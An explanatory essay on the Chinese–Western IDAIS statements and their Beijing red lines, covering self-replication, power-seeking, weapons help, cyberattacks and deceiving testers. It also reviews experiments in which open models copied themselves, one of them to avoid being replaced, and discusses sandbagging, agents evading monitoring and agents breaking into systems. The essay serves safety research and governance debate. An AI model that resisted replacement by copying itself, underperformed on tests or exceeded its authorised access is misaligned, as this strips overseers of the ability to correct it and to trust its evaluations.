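# Red lines on loss of control of AI in joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

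## What are these statements, and who signed them?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of closed meetings at which scientists and governance experts from China, the West and a few other places discuss the most serious risks of advanced AI. Each meeting has ended in a signed public statement. The five meetings so far took place at Ditchley Park in England (October 2023) and in Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026). The Singapore Consensus is a separate report, involving many of the same people, on which problems in technical safety research matter most. Scientists drew it up at a conference in Singapore in April 2025 and revised it after a second one in May 2026.

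The statements are unusual because Chinese and Western scientists, whose governments treat AI as a field of rivalry, signed a single list of things that AI systems must never do. They wrote much less about what AI systems should do, or whose values should guide them. This may be because people can agree on preventing a catastrophe without agreeing on ethics, because the drafters deliberately avoided those questions, or because the meetings had a narrower purpose. Choosing among these explanations depends partly on who attended the meetings and how they worked.

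### Red lines, loss of control and misuse

A red line is a capability that an AI system must not have, or an action it must not take, under any circumstances. A school's ban on peanuts is a red line, but a limit on the sugar in its puddings is not, because the school can keep revising how much sugar it allows.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A small example would be a shopping program that keeps placing orders after its owner has cancelled them and restores its own access to the bank card each time the owner removes it.

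Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write a convincing fake message from your bank. Unlike in a loss of control, the software does what its user wants. The difference matters for policy because checking who may use a system is a sensible defence against fraudsters but doesn't protect against a system that doesn't follow its legitimate owner's instructions.

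### How the meetings came about

Four scientists convened the first dialogue. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, home to his research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor, is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The organisers also call this meeting IDAIS-Oxford. FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, says in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) that it organised and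 facilitated the event, with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation as partners.

The work then passed to the Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded. The Forum began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI and had become an independent non-profit by May 2025, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The two organizations are still linked through Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and sits on the Forum's board.

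For each later meeting the Forum found a partner:

- In Beijing, on 10 and 11 March 2024, it was the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed research institute. This meeting produced the list of red lines.
- In Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, it was the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. The subject was how states should prepare for an AI emergency and how developers should show that their systems are safe.
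- In Shanghai, from 22 to 25 July 2025, there were two partners, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. The scientists discussed AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them.
- In London, from 17 to 19 April 2026, the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the talks at the Royal Society, which turned mainly to misuse. The dates and venue come from Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an account by the Tsinghua institute that Zhang founded.

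The known funding comes from American philanthropies. IDAIS states that the Safe AI Forum takes no funding from corporate AI labs. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026, with the 2026 grant filed under democracy, rights and governance. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* lists, among related grants, two awards to the Forum totalling $1,167,513 for its work on AI policy. These grants went to the organiser or to the series as a whole, so they do not show who paid for any particular meeting.

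### How the participants agree a text

In Beijing, a first day of technical and governance talks ended with a consensus statement, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the second day, the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the AI company 01.ai. The Venice participants spent the first half of their event on the text, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. In Shanghai, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The London group drafted and signed its statement over three days, according to *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London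 Declaration* (2026) from Tsinghua IIIS, the institute that Yao heads.

Two features of this procedure matter for interpreting what the statements leave out. First, anyone who drafted in Beijing on the Sunday presumably knew that Chinese officials would see the text on the Monday. Some drafting may well have happened earlier, since a day is short for a text in two languages. Second, the drafting was private. The accounts from FAR.AI and Tsinghua mention no vote and reproduce no drafts, so outsiders have only the final wording and cannot tell what someone proposed and the others struck out.

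None of the statements has legal force. Diplomats use "track II" for talks among people who do not officially represent their governments. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide by the American think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses this term. The guide is for organisers of meetings where participants from US and Chinese institutions discuss catastrophic risk. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, also classes the Ditchley and Beijing statements as track II, and adds that such initiatives have informed official negotiations. Zhang goes further and says that many governments, including China's, used the results as a reference when they wrote policies and regulations. He co-founded the series, so this is the organisers' view of their own influence.

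### The Singapore conferences

Singapore's exercise has closer ties to a government. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, credit Singapore with organising both conferences, which were called the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. For the 2026 edition, a state agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, supplied most of the secretariat. The rest came from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

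Contributing to this long report also implies less agreement than signing a statement of a page or two, since a contributor need not endorse every line. The report has lead writers, a steering committee of 14 and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, all of whom took part in their individual capacities. Casper and Mindermann describe it as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document".

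### The Ditchley statement

The first IDAIS statement is short, and most of the later ones extend some part of it. Its signatories named misuse and loss of control as separate dangers. They wrote that malicious actors could already bypass the safety filters on leading AI systems and might soon get help from those systems in developing weapons of mass destruction. They also wrote that future systems might "escape human control altogether", and that even aligned systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise existing institutions.

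They recommended that governments require registration of models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres, record AI incidents, and require independent audits of the most advanced developers. They also asked for "clear red lines". If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it at once. Developers would have to satisfy regulators before deployment that their systems would not cross these lines, and for the most advanced models they would have to do so during training as well. The statement's signatories also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund outside research in at least the same proportion.

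What the signatories did not do at Ditchley was say where any red line lay. They described the penalty for crossing one and left the lines blank. The Beijing meeting filled them in five months later, and the Venice signatories then asked developers to show that their systems would not cross lines such as those from Beijing, as the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* has it. (Noema is the Berggruen Institute's magazine.)

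CHAI published the statement in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ slightly. In the English version, the signatories believe that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", that is, a threat to human survival or to humanity's whole future. The Chinese version uses *jiang* (将), "will", instead of "may". The English version also requires advanced systems to align with their designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values", which the Chinese version calls "social norms and values". Neither version specifies whose judgment or which society's values should count. I would not conclude much from one pair of adjectives, but this is the sentence where the signatories came closest to discussing ethics.

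### Who signed

The signatories are a mixed group, with computer scientists at the centre. Three hold the Turing Award: Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Hinton joined at Beijing and has since won a Nobel Prize.

Fewer signatories work at companies, and most of those who do are in China. Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian of RealAI and Zhu Yibo of Stepfun have each signed at least once. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only signatory employed by a leading Western developer. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek appears on the lists of the first four meetings. The 2026 Singapore report has broader industry participation, with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

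Several signatories run institutes with ties to a state. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI signed at the meeting their institute hosted. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, directs the AI institute of a research academy under China's industry ministry, and Kwok-Yan Lam heads Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Former officials also signed, including Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The lists give no post for Fu.

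It is hard to judge how far the Chinese signatories represent wider opinion in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), whose president signed at Venice, attributes China's AI safety body to internationally connected policy entrepreneurs who wanted a body that could join talks abroad and still fit politics at home. That description fits many of the Chinese signatories, and it suggests they have practice in finding wording that works both in China and abroad.

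The signatories also included specialists in ethics and human rights. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first three statements. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, signed in Beijing, and Robinson, who had a career in human rights, signed in Venice. None of the three is listed as a signatory of the Shanghai statement.

The lists of the first four meetings, including the IDAIS list for Shanghai, compare as follows.

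| Meeting | Signatories | From mainland China | Already on an earlier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, 2023 | 19 | 4 | – |
| Beijing, 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 |

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of these four statements. Twenty-eight signed at least two, and six signed all four: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the organisers Gleave and Heide. The individual profiles on the IDAIS page differ from the lists of signatories in a few places. They list Zhang as having signed in Venice, which would make him the seventh person to sign all four. All four founding conveners signed again in London.

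Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore report's 2026 steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement by the end of 2025: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. A ninth member, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not on its list of signatories. Nine more IDAIS signatories are among the report's other contributors. Agreement between the Singapore report and the IDAIS statements is therefore partly agreement among the same people, and the two series should not be counted as independent evidence.

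## What do the Beijing red lines forbid?

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, contains five red lines, each a sentence or two long, and a plan for enforcing them. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to add to it at later meetings. They attributed the danger to both misuse and loss of control but did not say which lines addressed which cause, so the last two columns of this table are an interpretation.

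| Red line | No AI system should... | What the line rules out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | An ability | Loss of control |
| Power-seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Actions | Loss of control |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons | An effect on what people can do | Misuse |
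| Cyberattacks | "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | An ability | Mainly misuse |
| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | An ability | Loss of control |

The signatories clarified only the first red line, saying that it covers making a new AI system of similar or greater abilities as well as making an exact copy.

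### Weapons and cyberattacks

The weapons red line covers the simplest kind of misuse, in which someone wants a weapon and an AI system helps them. The signatories still wrote the rule for the system rather than the person, probably because developers can change what a system will explain but have no such control over terrorists.

The Beijing signatories did not say which user they had in mind when they ruled out "substantial" help with weapons, so two testers could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), Russell and eight other members of a council on AI concluded that a ban on weapons advice is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. A page about fermentation equipment might be useless to a novice but give a trained microbiologist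 exactly what they were missing.

The last part of the weapons red line bars AI systems from violating the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Those treaties bind states, so software cannot, strictly speaking, violate them. The signatories presumably meant that no system should help anyone else do so.

The cyberattack line applies only to attacks that an AI system carries out "autonomously". If a thief directs every step of a bank robbery and has a chatbot write the code, the line does not apply, although this is ordinary misuse. If the thief gives a single order and the system does the rest, the line applies. It would also apply if a system robbed the bank without being asked, which would be loss of control. The line therefore covers both loss of control and some misuse, though in practice a person seeking money is usually behind such an attack.

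Unlike the replication line, the cyberattack line has no exception for human approval. A security firm that tests its clients' defences with a fully automatic hacking tool may own a forbidden system, even if every client agreed to the test.

### Abilities and actions

The Beijing red lines forbid some capabilities and some actions. An AI system that is able to copy itself unaided crosses a line even if it never does so, whereas one that is able to gain power crosses a line only when it acts to gain it.

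When a red line forbids an ability, one success proves that the system has crossed it, but proving that it has not is much harder. The developer needs what *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls an inability argument, which is evidence that the system could not do the thing even if it were motivated to and faced no obstacles. A hundred failed attempts do not quite establish this, since the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from displaying it (performance). Testers see only performance. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a test score is therefore an inference about what a model can do, and that the inference depends on the tester's assumptions.

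When a red line forbids an action, the developer must show what the system tends to do when it has the chance. Researchers call this its propensity, as opposed to its capability. An agent complies with the power-seeking line if it could persuade someone to give it access to an administrator's account but reliably doesn't. Showing this requires many realistic tests that give the agent both a reason and an opportunity to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) lists several faults in existing tests of propensity. The tests often ask a model what it would do instead of observing what it does, and they often reduce the results to one score that depends on the mix of situations in the test. They can also fail to distinguish unwillingness from inability, so a model that is too weak to get into the account appears to be choosing not to.

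Defining power-seeking by an agent's actions rather than its abilities makes sense because the abilities it could use to gain power, such as planning, persuading and earning money, are also ones customers want it to have. Banning those abilities would amount to banning competent agents.

The lines about abilities are also ambiguous, because the signatories did not specify whether "able" describes a model by itself or the model in the place where it runs. A model that knows how to copy itself, but is kept on a sealed network, is able to do so only in the first sense. The choice of meaning determines what sort of safety case the developer would need, a safety case being a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes two relevant arguments. In an intrinsic argument, the developer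 shows that the system is incapable of serious harm however anyone uses or modifies it. In a control argument, the developer admits that the system is capable of harm and shows that restrictions keep it from using that capability. The developer would need an intrinsic argument under the first meaning of "able", but a control argument would be enough under the second, as long as nobody steals the model.

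Later readers have often flattened the differences between the lines:

- FAR.AI's announcement of the meeting, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, describes a ban on systems that "can" seek power, which turns the line about actions into a line about an ability.
- Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) puts "be able to" in front of the weapons line.
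- Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, quote the replication line without "be able to" and without "assistance". In that form it bans an action, and a single approval lifts the ban.
- Russell, who signed the statement, later told reporters that "we don't want AI systems to replicate themselves without permission", according to China Daily. He called such limits behavioural red lines.

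If the organisers and a signatory paraphrase this freely, the original grammar was perhaps less deliberate than a lawyer would assume. The wording still matters, because a developer who had to prove compliance would have to work from it. Ministers at the AI summit in Seoul two months later avoided the problem by warning of a "capability or propensity" to evade human oversight. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reproduces the passage.

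### An AI that trains its successor

On a close reading, an AI that designs and trains a stronger successor after a person clicks "approve" has probably still crossed the replication line. The line clearly applies, because the signatories counted new systems of greater ability as well as copies. The person gave explicit approval, but the line also requires human assistance.

One reason is that the signatories required approval *and* assistance. Somebody who only clicks to approve a training run hasn't assisted with it, unless clicking counts as assistance, in which case the word "assistance" adds nothing to the requirement.

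The other reason is the phrase "be able to". If the AI could have started the run without the click, it already had the forbidden ability, even if it asked first. To comply, it would have to be unable to start the run without the click.

The text does not specify how much the person must do or understand. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". Heide and McGurk of the Safe AI Forum co-wrote the paper, so the people who organise the dialogues acknowledge the gap. The paper, which grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, offers a partial measure. In describing a dangerous level of AI capability, it defines "little human assistance" as no more than the help of a handful of people with generic technical skills, and one person clicking a mouse would fall well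 within that limit.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the replication line, which Hadfield signed, and argue that approving an AI's work without understanding it is "meaningless". They propose that an independent auditor pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from an AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could.

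This addition is sensible, but it is not in the Beijing statement. "Explicit" describes how clearly somebody consents, not how much they know. Doctors use a separate word, "informed", to require that knowledge, and the Beijing signatories did not use it.

The example is close to current practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of the company's research and development work. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Correcting an AI's course is a kind of assistance, so the red line may allow such work. The Beijing text does not specify how little correction a person could give before the red line would forbid it.

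The signatories also did not say how large an improvement must be. They limited the weapons line with "substantially" and the cyberattack line with "serious", but the replication line has no such word. Taken literally, it covers a system that makes its own code run slightly faster. A precise threshold might not solve this, however. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and one of them argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the runaway process that people fear. A score on a coding test, for example, is easy to check, but a harmless system could exceed the threshold and a dangerous one could score below it.

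The word "itself" is also a problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can improve through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automatic graders and computers, without any one AI rewriting itself. If fifty agents each improve a small part of the next model, no single agent has improved itself or created a new system. The paper recommends specifying how much people are involved and at which points, and a usable definition of "assistance" would have to specify this too.

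### An agent that buys more computing power

Suppose an agent runs a company's weather forecasts. Its owner gives it $10,000 a month for computing, and it spends the whole sum on extra servers because they make the forecasts better. Does gaining this extra computing power count as seeking power?

The power-seeking line concerns actions, so the agent's ability to buy servers does not breach it. The signatories ruled out only undue increases, so they must have thought that some increases were acceptable. This one seems acceptable, because the owner allowed it and the agent used the servers for the owner's purpose. But that reasoning relies on the owner's permission, a standard that does not appear in the statement.

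Other researchers state that standard explicitly. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) defines power-seeking as "unauthorized expansion" of a system's capabilities, resources or control beyond its designed setting. Clymer and colleagues similarly want developers to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. The forecasting agent passes this test. It would fail if it spent the same $10,000 on finding ways around its own monitoring software, even if it stayed within budget, because the owner gave it the money for forecasts.

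Permission is a workable test of whether a gain in power is undue for most office software, but somebody has to decide who may give permission, and for what. If an owner gave an agent a billion dollars and told it to buy every server in a small country, leaving the hospitals with none, many people would call the purchase undue even though the owner had agreed and the law might allow it. If a government put an agent in charge of what a city's newspapers may print, its supporters would see lawful administration where its opponents would see a seizure of power. Both sides would have read the red line correctly. They would disagree about who may hold power, over whom and within what limits, and nobody can apply the word "unduly" without taking a side on those questions.

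The power-seeking line forbids "undue" increases in power, and deciding which increases are undue requires a value judgement. That makes it hard to tell when a system has crossed the line. In the World Economic Forum article, Russell and his fellow council members say a red line should be clear, meaning that people can define and measure the behaviour it forbids. The power-seeking line meets this standard least well of the five.

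Zeng Yi, who signed the Beijing statement, later tried to improve on it with Guan and other colleagues in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They call the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" and propose four of their own. One would stop AI from helping anyone carry out mass surveillance, mass manipulation or similar activities without consent. They suggest that consent could come from either democratic processes or the agreement of each individual, but these answers come from political philosophy and not all governments accept them. Zeng and colleagues also concede that an AI could gain undue influence over the public, notably through social media, without breaking any formal rule.

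The line is still useful against theft and fraud, though it is weak where someone in authority has approved the AI's actions. An agent that steals passwords to reach servers nobody gave it access to is acting unduly on almost any view of legitimate power, and much of what safety researchers fear looks like that.

The words "to" and "its" also narrow the power-seeking line. The signatories wrote of actions *to* increase power, which suggests a purpose, so the line may not cover a popular assistant that gains influence only because millions of people take its advice. They also wrote of an AI system increasing *its* power, so an agent that rigs an election for its owner and gains nothing itself does not cross the line as worded.

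### A model that scores low because it suspects a test

The first four lines concern what an AI system might do or help people to do. The deception line concerns whether the system misleads its designers and regulators about its ability or likelihood to cross those four. A model that leads its testers to think it cannot help design a weapon, when it can, may well cross the deception line, but a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not.

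The line on deception protects the tests on which the other lines depend. Suppose the school checks its lunches with a kit that reads "no peanuts" whatever is in the food. The kit adds no peanuts, but it makes every clean result in the school's files worthless. Similarly, a regulator who holds good test results for replication, power-seeking, weapons and cyberattacks knows very little if the model was able to shape those results. The regulator would therefore have to check for deception first, although the Beijing signatories list it last. *AI Deception* (2025) connects deception to replication in particular, on the grounds that a system can copy itself more easily if it can hide its capabilities. Zeng and colleagues make human oversight, which includes not misleading people, the foundation for enforcing all their other lines.

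The Beijing wording has two strengths. It includes both "likelihood" and "capability", so it covers a model that hides what it tends to do as well as one that hides what it can do. It also doesn't mention intention, so a tester only has to show that the system can cause the misunderstanding. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* instead defines deception as deliberately misleading humans in pursuit of the system's own goals, and a tester using that definition would have to find a way to prove intent.

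A model that deliberately scores low because it suspects a test is doing what researchers call sandbagging. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives nearly this case as an example of dangerous deception. Under the Beijing text, the subject of the test matters first. A low score misleads testers about a red line only if they believe it and the test covers a subject such as hacking or weapons design, rather than French grammar.

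Whether the model has crossed the line then depends on the word "consistently". One low score does not amount to misleading testers consistently, but the signatories ruled out the *ability* to do so, and a model that has recognised one test may well recognise the next. They did not say how many tests, or how many kinds of test, the model would have to cheat on, or how hard the testers would have to try to catch it. Without a qualifier, any system that gave one misleading answer about itself would be in breach. But "consistently" might not cover a model that misled its testers only once, on the test that decided its release, even though that could do more damage than misleading them every week in minor ways.

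The ability to deceive testers is also hard to measure, because the best evidence of deception usually comes when it has stopped working. If testers discover, perhaps from a model's written reasoning, that it held back, they no longer misunderstand what it can do. A regulator therefore needs a way to measure the ability without being deceived. One option is to tell a model to hide something and see whether the usual checks find it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a similar proposal by other researchers, in which a company directs an AI to subvert its research and watches whether its oversight systems notice. This shows what a model can get away with when instructed, but not whether it would do the same unprompted. The signatories ruled out the ability regardless of a model's propensity to use it.

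### The enforcement plan

The signatories wanted governments to start at once by having developers register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Each government would then know about the most advanced AI within its borders and have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading or running. The Ditchley group had already asked for models to be registered. If training runs were registered too, a government would know about a model before it was finished.

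The plan relies mainly on trade to put pressure on countries. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and an international audit would determine whether each country's rules met the standard. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The auditors would assess governments as well as set conditions for companies, which is a lot to ask of rival countries. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers and for broad sharing of AI's benefits, but they did not design the institutions or say what a fair share would be.

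The signatories repeated the Ditchley demand that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety, but some asked for less when they spoke for themselves. Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China reports that later that month Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, publicly supported at least 10 or 15%. He cited the makers of nuclear power equipment, who he said devote 95% of their research and development spending to safety. According to the newsletter, Zhang Ya-Qin also publicly supported a figure below a third.

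Developers would have to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The Beijing text mentions rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. Russell had said at Ditchley that developers who cannot show their approach is safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop", as CHAI reported.

Proof, which sounds like the most secure of these, has limits when a system can change itself. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies a procedure that checks each change an AI proposes to make to itself. If the proposals can refer to themselves, no procedure that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject every false one. This result is about whether a change is an improvement, not whether it is safe, but it is a warning to anyone hoping for a general method of certifying self-modifying AI. Checking becomes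 possible again if the developer limits the number of proposals and the effort spent evaluating each, though the guarantee then covers only the score that the procedure measures.

Putting the burden of proof on developers helps when the facts are uncertain. If nobody knows whether a model can copy itself, the developer has failed to prove that it can't, and the model stays off the market. But this doesn't resolve unclear wording, because no developer can prove that an agent will never gain power "unduly" until someone defines what that means.

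The signatories asked for methods to "operationalize" the red lines, or make them measurable, before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them. By March 2025, only a year after the meeting, researchers were reporting that AI systems had copied themselves in tests without human help.

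## Have AI systems already crossed these lines?

AI systems have crossed the replication line in laboratory tests, the first time within a year of the Beijing meeting. In 2026, AI agents that were also being tested broke into real computers belonging to unrelated companies, which is the best evidence so far that a system has crossed the power-seeking line. Whether AI systems have crossed the self-improvement and deception lines depends on terms that the Beijing signatories left undefined.

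### Copying experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first crossing in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself there, and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success only if the copy worked like the original and kept running independently of it. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five.

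Neither model ever refused. Some failures were clumsy, such as one in which the model identified a possible conflict between programs and shut down the one it was running on.

The group's March 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, covered 32 models and set a harder task, in which each model had to copy itself onto a separate virtual machine using login details that the researchers supplied. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials (the paper's discussion section counts nine), and the two best succeeded seven times. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on a general benchmark also copied themselves more often (correlation 0.69), so the stronger open models released since would probably do better.

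One success is enough to prove that a model has the ability, so having only ten trials hardly matters for the eleven models that succeeded. It matters more for the other 21, because a model that succeeds one time in ten on average would still fail all ten trials about 35% of the time. Some of those 21 may therefore have the ability as well.

The Fudan group also reported, on weaker evidence, that a model had copied itself without explicit instructions. The researchers gave an agent a notice that a new version would permanently replace it, and asked it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" during the upgrade. It copied itself onto another server. The researchers blamed a conflict between the model's long-term goal and what people wanted, but they had told it to keep the system running, and copying itself was a way to do that. They also described a single case and gave no success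 rate, so we can infer little about what models tend to do.

### Why the developers reported low risk

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also run self-replication tests and reached the opposite conclusion. According to the Fudan follow-up, DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in April 2024, and OpenAI tested o1 in December 2024 and o3-mini in February 2025. The models completed few of the key tasks. Differences in test design explain most of the disagreement.

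| | Fudan tests | OpenAI and Google DeepMind tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had to install | Its own model and program | Mostly a smaller model from another company |
| What counted as success | A complete copy that ran and answered | Completing each of several separate tasks |
| The danger in view | Copying onto a machine within reach | Surviving and spreading in the outside world |
| Models tested | Open models | The developers' own closed models |

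The developers set a much higher threshold. OpenAI reserved its top risk level for a model that could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, get past current security to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or do AI research without human help. An agent that passed every Fudan trial could still fall far short of this threshold because it couldn't earn the money to rent a server.

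The two sides also tested different models. The Fudan group left out closed models such as o1 because a "copy" of one would still depend on the company's server. If OpenAI switched that server off, both the original and the copy would stop. A finding that Qwen can copy itself therefore does not contradict a finding that o1 cannot.

The Fudan researchers offered a less charitable explanation, that the developers had not drawn out their models' full abilities. They noted that the models they tested had copied themselves despite ranking below o1 and Gemini 1.0 on public leaderboards. This suggests that o1 might have done better with a different set-up. But the Fudan group overstated the similarity in describing its protocol as the same one the developers had used, since it had changed both the task and the way the agent planned.

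OpenAI and Fudan also graded their tests differently. When OpenAI's staff read the runs that seemed to have passed, they found that the agents had silently left out major parts of the task, for example by installing an easier model than the one requested. The Fudan testers checked that the right programs were running and that the copy replied to a greeting, which is weak evidence that a copy can do everything the original can.

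The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached an intermediate conclusion. Its RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, split replication into 20 families of tasks, including obtaining resources, copying a model onto new computers and keeping it there. AISI concluded that none of the five models it tested posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. But the best model had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

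This disagreement is not between China and the West. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 Chinese and Western models against its own thresholds. It found that none had crossed the red line for replication, though a few reasoning models had reached the lower threshold that serves as an early warning.

The wording of the Beijing line is much closer to the Fudan test than to the developers' tests, because the signatories did not mention an AI earning money or surviving outside a test environment.

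The Fudan researchers approved the copying by asking for it and assisted by providing a machine and a password, so one could object that it falls outside the red line. The approval doesn't matter, since an agent that can copy itself when told to has the same ability when nobody has approved. The objection about assistance is stronger, because without the researchers' machine the agents would have had nowhere to copy themselves. But people already give agents access to several computers for everyday jobs such as managing servers, as the Fudan group pointed out, and an agent with that access needs no further help.

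Open models have therefore crossed the replication line in tests. Nobody has shown a closed model doing this on a guarded server. Investigators of the 2026 incidents described below did not report any model copying its weights to an outside machine.

The answer depends on how the red line is worded. In a 2024 text that the Fudan follow-up quotes, Russell would forbid attempts at self-replication, successful or not, because they "indicate unacceptable intent". The agents in the main Fudan trials were following instructions when they copied themselves, so their copying doesn't indicate such intent.

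Newer tests come closer to addressing Russell's question. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a scenario in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services that an agent has to maintain. The concern is that this pressure will lead the agent to make more copies than its quotas allow. The test measures propensity, which matters a great deal for safety but not for this red line.

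### AI research with people still in charge

The first Beijing line also covers self-improvement. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. At Anthropic, Claude models lead about a quarter of research and development.

People still correct that work and approve the results, so it probably does not cross the red line if the line covers only what actually happens.

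But the line is about ability, and the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to what it could do without people. A machine that cooks a quarter of a restaurant's dishes without help still couldn't run the kitchen alone if it couldn't order ingredients. Making a better AI model also takes many steps, and a single step that the models can't do would be enough to keep them from crossing the line.

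Records of human approval don't show whether a line has been crossed either, because a laboratory might keep having people approve everything long after its models could work without them.

People probably do not approve "each step" in a strict sense either. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, agents worked for 10 to 34 hours without human input. If research agents work similarly, people approve the assignment at the start and the result at the end, while the agent makes hundreds of decisions that nobody sees until later, if at all.

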